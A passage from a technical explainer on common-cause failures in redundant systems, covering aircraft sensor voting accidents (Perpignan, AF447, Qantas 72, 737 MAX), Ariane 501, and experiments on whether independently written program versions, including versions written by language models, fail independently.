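These accidents show that shared causes occur in well-designed aircraft, but they are known because redundancy failed, and a list of them is not enough to calculate how often this happens. That would also require the number of safe flights and the number of shared causes that did only partial damage and went unreported. Eastern's count of detector changes supplies a denominator, but the calculation still starts from an accident already selected for study.

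Cherry & Associates provide a comparison that does not begin with an accident. They looked at the service record of an airliner with three electrical generating channels. Each channel failed about 9.5 times in 10,000 flights, so multiplication predicts the loss of all three at

(9.5 × 10⁻⁴)³ = 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight.

In service, total failures were several hundred times more frequent. The consultancy also found a significant gap for hydraulic systems. It attributed most of the difference to common causes and a smaller part to faults that stay hidden until a maintenance check.

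If "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, all three generators were lost between about 3 and 6 times in ten million flights. In a simple beta-factor model, that would make β roughly 0.0003 to 0.0006. Humphreys' scheme gives 0.001 even to a design with perfect grades, so the scoring schemes would have overestimated β for these generators. Even at this lower β, shared causes would account for almost every total failure. The course notes don't name the aircraft or give the number of events, and a rate this low takes millions of flights to measure, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication of the scale of the error.

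## Which sensor and software faults have defeated redundant channels?

A channel that stops working is fairly easy to handle, because the others can take over. A sensor or computer that keeps running but supplies a wrong value is harder, because the aircraft needs a way to tell which channel is right. Airliners usually carry three of each important sensor and compare their readings. This works well when one sensor is wrong, but it can fail badly when two are wrong for the same reason.

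### How three channels vote

Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. A computer reads all three sensors and uses the median, which is the middle reading. One sensor that jams or jumps can't push the median outside the range of the two good readings, whereas it would shift an average by a third of its error. The computer also discards any sensor that strays too far from the median. With a limit of 3 degrees, the vote works like this:

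| Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | True angle | Median | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0° | 5.1° | 20.0° | 5° | 5.1° | C, which is faulty |
| 4.2° | 3.8° | 15.0° | 15° | 4.2° | C, which is working |
| 1.0° | 9.0° | 17.0° | 5° | 9.0° | A and C, leaving nothing to compare |

In the second row, A and B have the same fault, so the computer rejects the only good sensor. The median reflects agreement among the sensors, whether or not they match the true angle. The third row is less dangerous in one respect, because the computer can detect a problem.

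The Airbus A330's control computers use the median of three values for most flight data, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). If one unit's value differs from the median by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computers ignore that unit for the rest of the flight without warning the crew.

Voting also changes the arithmetic. For three of the familiar channels on a one-hour flight, the figure of 10⁻¹² holds only if a failed channel goes silent and one working channel is enough. If a failed channel gives wrong values, two failures are enough to spoil the vote, and there are three possible pairs:

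3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

That is thirty times the catastrophic limit, and higher than the 10⁻⁸ for two channels that fail silently. In practice, two unrelated faults seldom produce the same wrong reading, so they rarely outvote a good sensor. A shared cause is much more likely to make two channels give the same wrong value.

### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), summarizes the accident.

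The fault began three days earlier, when workers rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Airbus requires tape over the gaps around each sensor because the outside vanes are heated but the insides are not. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there. About twenty minutes after take-off, at 32,000 feet, the water froze and both sensors stuck, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Those readings were normal for cruise and close to each other, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

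The BEA attributed the loss of the A320's stall protections to two sensors becoming blocked almost simultaneously and at almost the same angle, according to the findings reproduced in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*. The third sensor still worked, but when the three were compared, it was the one that disagreed with the other two.

One check on board did not depend on the sensors agreeing. One set of computers estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the two results stopped matching, a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but nobody noticed it.

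The pilots then decided to test the protections that the ice had disabled. Airbus specifies an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this test, but the pilots began it at about 4,000 and levelled off at 3,000. They let the speed fall and waited for the computers to stop the wing from stalling. The minimum speeds on their displays were too low, because the computers derived them from the frozen sensors.

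At 99 knots, sensor 3 triggered the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. As the aircraft rolled from side to side, its three airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated all three air data computers as failed and switched to its most basic mode, in which the pilots have to trim by hand. They did not, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

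In 2014 ice blocked the same two sensors on an Airbus A321 over Spain. This time the sensors stuck at an angle slightly above the one that triggers stall protection, so the computer pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not near a stall. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that the computer rejected the data from sensor 3, which had not frozen, because they differed from the data from sensors 1 and 2. The captain could hold the aircraft level only by keeping his sidestick two-thirds of the way back.

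Technicians on the ground at first messaged the crew to suggest turning off the unit fed by sensor 3 if necessary. The pilots tried it, and nothing improved. The technicians suspected the other two sensors only after looking at the readings. When the crew turned off one of the two units fed by those sensors, the flight controls dropped to a simpler mode and the false protection stopped.

### Air France 447: three iced probes

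Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed readings came from three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each probe fed a separate air data channel, but all three were exposed to the same conditions in the cloud.

According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals temporarily blocked the probes, and the measured speeds became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer stall protections. The pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The aircraft stalled and fell from cruising altitude to the sea in about four and a half minutes.

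The flight control system rejected the air data as designed, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article on the accident. It could not supply a correct speed, because no probe could be relied on. The ice affected the probes differently, so their readings disagreed and the computers detected the problem. If all three had iced up identically, their matching wrong speeds would have passed the comparison, as the readings from the two frozen sensors did at Perpignan.

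The crash was still avoidable after the airspeed readings were lost, because the loss was temporary and crews had a procedure for it. The loss was also a foreseeable common-cause failure. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had identified the icing problem and begun to address it, but not yet on this aircraft. European regulators knew that probe icing was serious but had decided not to require replacement of the probes.

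### Qantas 72: a filter that every computer shared

Airbus had seen two incorrect sensors outvote a correct one long before Perpignan. The first control software for the A330 and A340 handled angle of attack in the same way as the A320's. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left.

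Airbus redesigned the calculation to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, instead of the median. If either sensor moved too far from the median of all three, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then took a fresh reading. If a sensor stayed too far from the median for more than a second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The ATSB used simulation to trace the effects of these spikes.

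| Time since first spike | Reading of sensor 1 | Angle used by the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2° | 2.3°, the average of sensors 1 and 2 |
| 0 seconds | Jumps to a false high value | 2.3°, held from memory |
| Under 1 second | Returns to normal, too soon for rejection | 2.3°, held from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2, or about 26° |

The computer took its new reading without comparing the three sensors or limiting how fast the value could change. An angle of 26 degrees would mean an imminent stall, so two protective functions moved the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's sidestick had no effect on the pitch. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, more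 mildly.

The aircraft had three air data units, two of which worked correctly throughout. Its three primary flight control computers each had a command lane and a monitor lane, with software written by different teams. But the teams all followed the same Airbus specification, so every computer contained the same gap at 1.2 seconds.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had listed a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract and classed it as hazardous. That class allowed a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, but Airbus aimed for 10⁻⁹. The analysts found only one scenario that could cause it, simultaneous errors in two air data units. They used failure analyses by the units' manufacturers to calculate its probability as below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them.

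The A330 and A340 had flown over 28 million hours, and this was the only known event of its kind. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the legal limit, as the ATSB pointed out, but 36 times Airbus's target. This rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event. More importantly, the calculated figure applied to a different sequence of failures from the one that occurred.

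Even that other sequence may have been more likely than the calculation suggested. Seven weeks after the Qantas flight, two sensors froze together on the A320 near Perpignan because the fuselage had been rinsed improperly. That was a different type of aircraft, but a calculation based on failure analyses of electronic units would not obviously account for this kind of maintenance error.

The ATSB never established why the unit sent spikes, though its processor had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. The fault occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the unit's self-tests were not designed to catch it. Airbus afterwards redesigned the way its computers process the angle of attack.

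### Byzantine faults

Voting assumes that every computer receives the same three readings. A Byzantine fault breaks that assumption because one faulty source sends different values to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals besieging a city, one of them a traitor who tells one general to attack and another to retreat. In electronics, this can happen when a weak signal falls between the voltages for 0 and 1, so that one receiver reads it as 0 and another as 1.

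Healthy computers can try to resolve a disagreement by exchanging the values they received. Suppose source A sends a 1 to computer B and a 2 to computer C. When C reports its 2 to B, B cannot tell whether A is faulty or C is misreporting what A sent.

A fourth participant solves this. If A sends 1, 1 and 2 to B, C and D, and they exchange what they received, all three hold the same set of values and all three choose 1. If A is healthy and D is the faulty one, B and C each hold at least two copies of the correct value and still agree. Lamport and his colleagues proved the general rule for ordinary, unsigned messages:

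participants needed = 3f + 1,

where f is the number of faulty ones. One such fault therefore takes four participants, whereas three are enough to outvote one sensor that gives everyone the same wrong reading.

Qantas 72 is a documented example of something very close to a Byzantine fault, in which a source sends conflicting values to different receivers. The two lanes of each control computer were designed to sample the air data at slightly different moments, so that one disturbance would be less likely to affect both. When the value from one faulty unit jumped up and down within a second, the two lanes calculated different angles of attack from it. The lanes were reading a single changing signal at different times, but the effect on them was much the same as if the unit had sent conflicting values.

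The disagreement then spread through equipment that was behaving as designed:

1. In the first pitch-down, the monitor lane of computer 1 found that the elevators were not where it calculated they should be. Computer 1 lost control of the elevators and its role as the master computer.
2. Computer 3 took over as master, found a disagreement between its own lanes and shut down. Computer 2 became the master, and the crew later restarted computer 3.
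3. In the second pitch-down, computer 2 lost control of the elevators and computer 3 shut down again.
4. The master role returned to computer 1, which could no longer run the normal control mode. The aircraft dropped to alternate law and lost its automatic trim.

A single bad air data unit caused faults in all three primary computers. The comparison between lanes was designed on the assumption that a mismatch meant a fault inside the computer, and it could not recognise a fault in the incoming data.

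### Ariane 5 flight 501: the same program twice

The clearest case of identical software failing together is the first flight of the Ariane 5, an uncrewed rocket. On 4 June 1996, it veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight and broke up. The rocket got its position and motion from two inertial reference units, which the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) described as having identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was a "hot" standby, already running so that it could take over.

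The units' software came largely from Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the units before launch, kept running after lift-off because Ariane 4 had needed it to, though it served no purpose by then on Ariane 5. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit.

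The programmers had protected similar conversions nearby against this error, but not this one. The unit shut down its processor, as specified. BTW Media reports that the two identical units failed about one data cycle apart, or some 70 milliseconds. The standby failed first, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to when the active one failed. The computer then interpreted diagnostic data from that unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

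Shutting down a processor is a sensible response to a random hardware fault because the other unit will almost certainly be healthy. It did not help here because both units ran the same program on the same motion data, so P(B given A) was 1.

Ground tests could have revealed the error, but those with a realistic trajectory simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. The units' specification also omitted Ariane 5's trajectory. The corrections listed in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include a review of how the rocket's systems manage double failures.

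### The 2025 Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without pilot input in smooth, clear air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The crew diverted to Tampa.

Four weeks later Airbus told airlines that one hardware version of the ELAC, a flight control computer that moves the elevators and ailerons, was vulnerable during exposure to solar flares when running software L104, according to the notice quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. Tom's Hardware's *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix* put the number of affected aircraft at roughly 6,000, and European regulators required airlines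 to go back to earlier software before the next flight. Most could do so quickly, but some older jets needed new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to SIDC's *Single event upset*.

An A320 has two ELACs, so a weakness in one version could be present in both, but this does not show that both failed. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that one computer, ELAC 2, had malfunctioned, and none of these accounts mentions a fault in the other. AeroInside also quotes a remark that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switch change", which would suggest that the second unit was available to take over. The NTSB's report of 29 January 2026 is preliminary, and preliminary reports do not determine a cause. The recall removed a possible common-mode failure, but this evidence does not show that one had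 occurred.

Radiation is a less complete common cause than a software error like Ariane's. A particle strikes one chip at one moment, so two computers with the same weakness will usually be upset at different times. They do share the same sky, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that a computer has an upset with a probability of 10⁻³ per hour during solar storms, which cover 1 per cent of flying time, and 10⁻⁶ per hour otherwise:

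- The average for one computer is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- Multiplying two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for both in the same hour.
- Calculating storm hours and quiet hours separately gives 10⁻⁸, about 80 times as much.

Space weather makes the two computers' failures dependent, much as a shared check schedule does for two backups whose failures stay hidden until a check. Nearly all the double failures occur during storms. In its Qantas report, the ATSB had already called high-energy particles an ongoing risk for airborne equipment. It considered a particle strike one possible trigger in that case but could neither confirm nor exclude it.

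### The Boeing 737 MAX had no vote to defeat

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, also began with a bad angle-of-attack reading. They killed 346 people in all. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The weakness was simpler in this case, because the MAX carries two angle-of-attack sensors but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

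In both Boeing 737 MAX accidents, one angle-of-attack sensor read far too high while the other was still working. On the Lion Air aircraft, a badly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees above the true angle. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not keep control. Because MCAS used only one sensor at a time, the independence of the two sensors did not matter. In a fault tree for unwanted MCAS operation, the false reading would sit under an OR gate, and its probability would not be multiplied by that of a second sensor failure.

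Boeing had classed unwanted MCAS operation in normal flight as a major failure condition, assuming that pilots would recognise and counter it. Failure conditions in that class are not subject to the 10⁻⁹ limit or the ban on single failures. The error was in this classification, which Boeing made before any calculation of redundancy.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS from operating if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison cannot identify the faulty sensor, but it doesn't need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. It would have caught the fault in both accidents, but it would not catch two sensors frozen at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. European regulators later pressed Boeing for a third source of angle of attack, calculated from other measurements. Water in the vanes would not directly affect the calculated value, but it could also get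 into a third vane if all three were washed together.

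## Do separately designed channels fail independently?

The two guidance units on Ariane 5 failed together because they ran the same program on the same data. The main defence against such an error is dissimilarity, building redundant channels from different designs, hardware or software so that one mistake does not affect them all. Designers can also vary the data, as Airbus did on the A330, where the two lanes of each computer sample the sensors at slightly different moments. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, both methods typically add only limited independence.

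### What differs on board an airliner

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an early case, the system that controls the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Two different programs run on two different processors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold for a set time, the system disconnects, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures. The pair therefore only has to detect an error, which it can do unless both programs make the same one.

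Airbus went further with its fly-by-wire aircraft. The A320 has two types of flight control computer, with different processors from different manufacturers. Each computer has a command lane and a monitor lane with separately written software, so the aircraft carries four programs. The A330 uses the same design, and its secondary computers use simpler control laws than its primary ones.

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers with three lanes each, and the three lanes use processors of different makes. Three different compilers translate the software, but they all work from the same source code. If the primary computers fail, the pilots' commands can reach the control surfaces through simpler electronics.

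| System | What differs | What the channels share |
|---|---|---|
| A310 slats and flaps | Programs and processors | Requirements for the function |
| Airbus fly-by-wire | Computer types, and the software in each lane | Specifications, air data, and identical copies of each computer type |
| Boeing 777 primary computers | Processors and compilers | Source code and requirements |

The 777's arrangement protects against a fault in a processor design or compiler, but a mistake in the source code reaches all nine lanes. Airbus's separate programs also protect against one team's coding mistake. They did not help on Qantas 72, because the error was in the specification that both lanes followed. Researchers can measure whether two teams make different mistakes when each writes its own program from the same correct requirements.

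### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming relies on the expectation that separate teams make different mistakes. Several teams write a program to the same requirements, every version runs on each input, and a vote selects the output. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California at Irvine, doubted that the versions would fail independently, because they suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

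Knight and Leveson asked students to write a program that decides, from radar echoes, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program had to check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produce 241 results for each input. They corrected ambiguities in the specification that another research group had found while using it. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a version in Pascal, without discussing the work with each other.

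Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs, which they estimated to represent about twenty years of use. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong or if it crashed.

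The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. But 1,255 inputs defeated more than one version at a time:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson tested independence by using each version's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions should fail together by chance. Their figures imply that this would happen on roughly 126 inputs, a tenth of the number observed. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, when chance would have produced less than one. The observed total of inputs on which two or more versions failed was about 100 standard deviations above the expected total (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

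The students' shared background does not explain the result, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved both universities. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version failed on all of them. If the versions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures for that pair would be less than one.

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half involved two or more versions. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in limited-precision arithmetic. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. That omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first version also failed in all 37 of the cases where the second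 did. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not used the method properly. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results.

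The critics mainly complained that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were used to decide whether a program could enter the experiment, and came after the students' own testing. They agreed that their procedures would not be enough for software on which lives depend. But their versions failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, far less often than the versions in the only UCLA experiment that reported a failure rate that can be compared with theirs.

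Avizienis also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because voting compares outputs, and two different faults can make the output wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested whether failures coincided. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which was 64 pages long while theirs was six, prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

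One critic also objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its channels make *similar* errors, since otherwise the voter detects the disagreement. Detecting a disagreement is enough for safety on the A310's flaps, but a fly-by-wire aircraft still needs an answer. Another critic suggested voting on each result separately. Knight and Leveson repeated their analysis that way, and the outcome was identical.

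The strongest support for their conclusion came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions. The project used a method closely related to that of the six-version UCLA study, and one of the critics took part. It too found that failures were not independent. The reply gives single-version and three-version failure rates for three experiments:

| Experiment | Versions | One version | Three versions voting | Approximate rate if independent |
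|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes every version has the average failure rate. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17 in the Knight and Leveson experiment and 30 in NASA's. Voting helped Kelly's versions little, but they failed so often, perhaps on deliberately difficult inputs, that even independence would have helped little. With the most reliable versions, independence would have given a failure rate nearly thirty times lower than the measured one. This fits the beta-factor models, in which a shared cause matters more as individual failures become rarer.

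The critics' fair points are that the programs were only a few hundred lines long and that students wrote them. But the UCLA experiments also used students, and the programs in the six-version study, at about 1,250 lines or more, were still small by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson saw no obvious reason why professionals would make fewer mistakes in common. They limited their conclusion to the program they tested and did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

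### Why separate teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) starts from the observation that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the fraction of programs that would fail on it, out of all those that competent teams might write for a given specification.

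Now pick two programs at random and run both on an input that arises in use:

1. One program fails with probability equal to the average difficulty, mean(θ).
2. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the teams worked separately.
3. Averaged over all inputs, both fail with probability mean(θ²).

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The last line can therefore be rewritten as

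P(both fail) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ).

The first term is the product of the versions' failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so on average separately written versions fail together more often than that product implies, even if the teams never communicated.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version fails on the rest.

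| | Hard inputs (1%) | Other inputs (99%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Both of two versions fail | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Each version fails on average once in a thousand inputs, so independence predicts a joint failure probability of 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. The true value is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, because the failures of both versions are concentrated in the same 1% of inputs, where each fails with probability 0.1. The difference, 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs.

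If version A has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the probability that B also fails, P(B given A), is 0.1 rather than 0.001. In a beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.1. With a third version, the probability that all three fail would drop to 10⁻⁵, whereas independence would predict 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic has the same form as in the solar storm example, with hard inputs in place of stormy hours.

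Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which inputs vary more widely in difficulty. About 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, the hardest cause 10 per cent of programs to fail, and the average version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, majority voting among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but with this spread of difficulty it would take seventeen.

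Adding versions can also make a system less reliable. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some set of inputs, a majority vote on those inputs will usually be wrong, and a vote among more versions will be wrong more often. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions for illustration, since they had little data on real ones.

The result describes an average over all the pairs of versions that might have been written. A particular pair may do much better, and in Knight and Leveson's data many pairs of imperfect versions never failed together. But knowing that the teams worked separately does not let an engineer identify such a pair in advance.

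### Can different methods beat independence?

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population of programs, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods. Write θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) for the difficulty of input x under methods A and B. The probability that both versions fail becomes

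P(both fail) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. If the methods are the same, it equals Eckhardt and Lee's variance. If inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

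An extension of the earlier example shows how demanding this is. If each method has its own hard 1 per cent of inputs, on which its versions fail with probability 0.1, the joint failure probability depends on how much the two hard sets overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ | 100 times higher |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10 times higher |
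| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | Equal |
| 0% | 0 | Lower |

If B's hard inputs were scattered at random, they would include 1 per cent of A's, so that row corresponds to independence. Joint failures can be rarer than this only if one method is better than usual on the inputs where the other is weak. With an overlap of 10 per cent, joint failures are more frequent than under independence but still only a tenth as frequent as when both channels use the same method, a large benefit in practice.

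To seek such a benefit, a manager can isolate the teams and hope that they differ, or can prescribe different methods to force them to differ. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky presume in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (1999) that forcing is better. The 777's three compilers force a difference only in how the source code is translated, whereas a backup with simpler control laws has different requirements to meet.

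Nobody can determine the covariance from a development plan, however. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that need one working version out of several. For systems that need two out of three, any simple rule seemed to require conditions that nobody could verify in practice. Debugging during testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines.

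Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) and found clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement about how much more. They considered the reliability of a particular diverse system hard to assess because that requires measuring how dependent its versions are.

### Versions written by language models

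The expense of hiring a separate team for each version long discouraged N-version programming. Language models can now write many versions cheaply, so researchers are again studying whether the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with software agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs.

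The versions were again reliable, and 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted about 115, so the researchers rejected independence (z = 29.2). That is 3.7 times the predicted number, compared with ten times in 1986, but the comparison makes the agents look better than they should because the test counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or eighteen.

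The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and another two failed together on ten more, so 18 seems to be the correct number. If so, two randomly chosen versions would fail together on about 57 inputs in a million, whereas squaring the average failure rate predicts 0.15 in a million.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain a long, thin triangle. The mistake occurred across languages and agent systems. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both versions had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

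The researchers also tested all 17,296 groups of three versions with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single versions. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. The improvement was about threefold, compared with about seventeenfold for voting among the 1986 versions. Voting corrects the mistakes of a version when the other two don't share them, as with the worst version, which failed 10,469 times, but it can't help a group in which two of the three make the circle mistake.

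The experiment is limited by its use of a single specification, now four decades old, and Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the confounders. They attribute some failures involving angles to an ambiguity in the specification, so a few of these may only be disagreements with their reference program. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity. Most of the joint failures come from the circle mistake, which is an error in geometry and not a result of ambiguity.

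A second study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), used more problems but smaller tests. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Among the remaining solutions, about 66 per cent of pairs failed together on ordinary inputs significantly more often than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as those of the maximum permitted size, 72 per cent did.

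Their chance level assumes that every test is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some tests are harder than others, even programs with no common origin will fail together more often than that. Nogueira and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, but the excess still reflects both difficult tests and tendencies that the models share. Comparing pairs of solutions with one another avoids some of this ambiguity. Solutions from the same model failed on the same tests more often than solutions from different models, and the gap was wider on extreme inputs.

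To measure what voting achieved, the researchers calculated the share of the possible gain under independence that it delivered:

| Group of versions | Solved completely, three versions | Share of possible gain | Solved completely, five versions | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| More than one model | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

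A single version solved a problem completely 88 per cent of the time, so five versions added only three percentage points. Groups from the same model solved more problems but gained less from voting, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the surviving solutions, and a group of only good programs starts from a higher level.

Nogueira and colleagues also tried something close to forced diversity by asking the models for unconventional solutions, but this made almost no difference to which inputs the programs failed on. Changing the programming language made failures slightly less correlated, and changing the model reduced the correlation more. The least correlated pairs included strong models from different developers, though even those failed together more often than expected by chance.

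## What is the number worth if independence cannot be proved?

If engineers could test a complete system for long enough, they could count its failures and would not need to assume that its channels fail independently. The length of the test depends on the rate they want to show. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that

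λ is below 3/n.

Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours. The last column of the table shows how long the hypothetical fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take to accumulate the required hours.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | Imaginary fleet |
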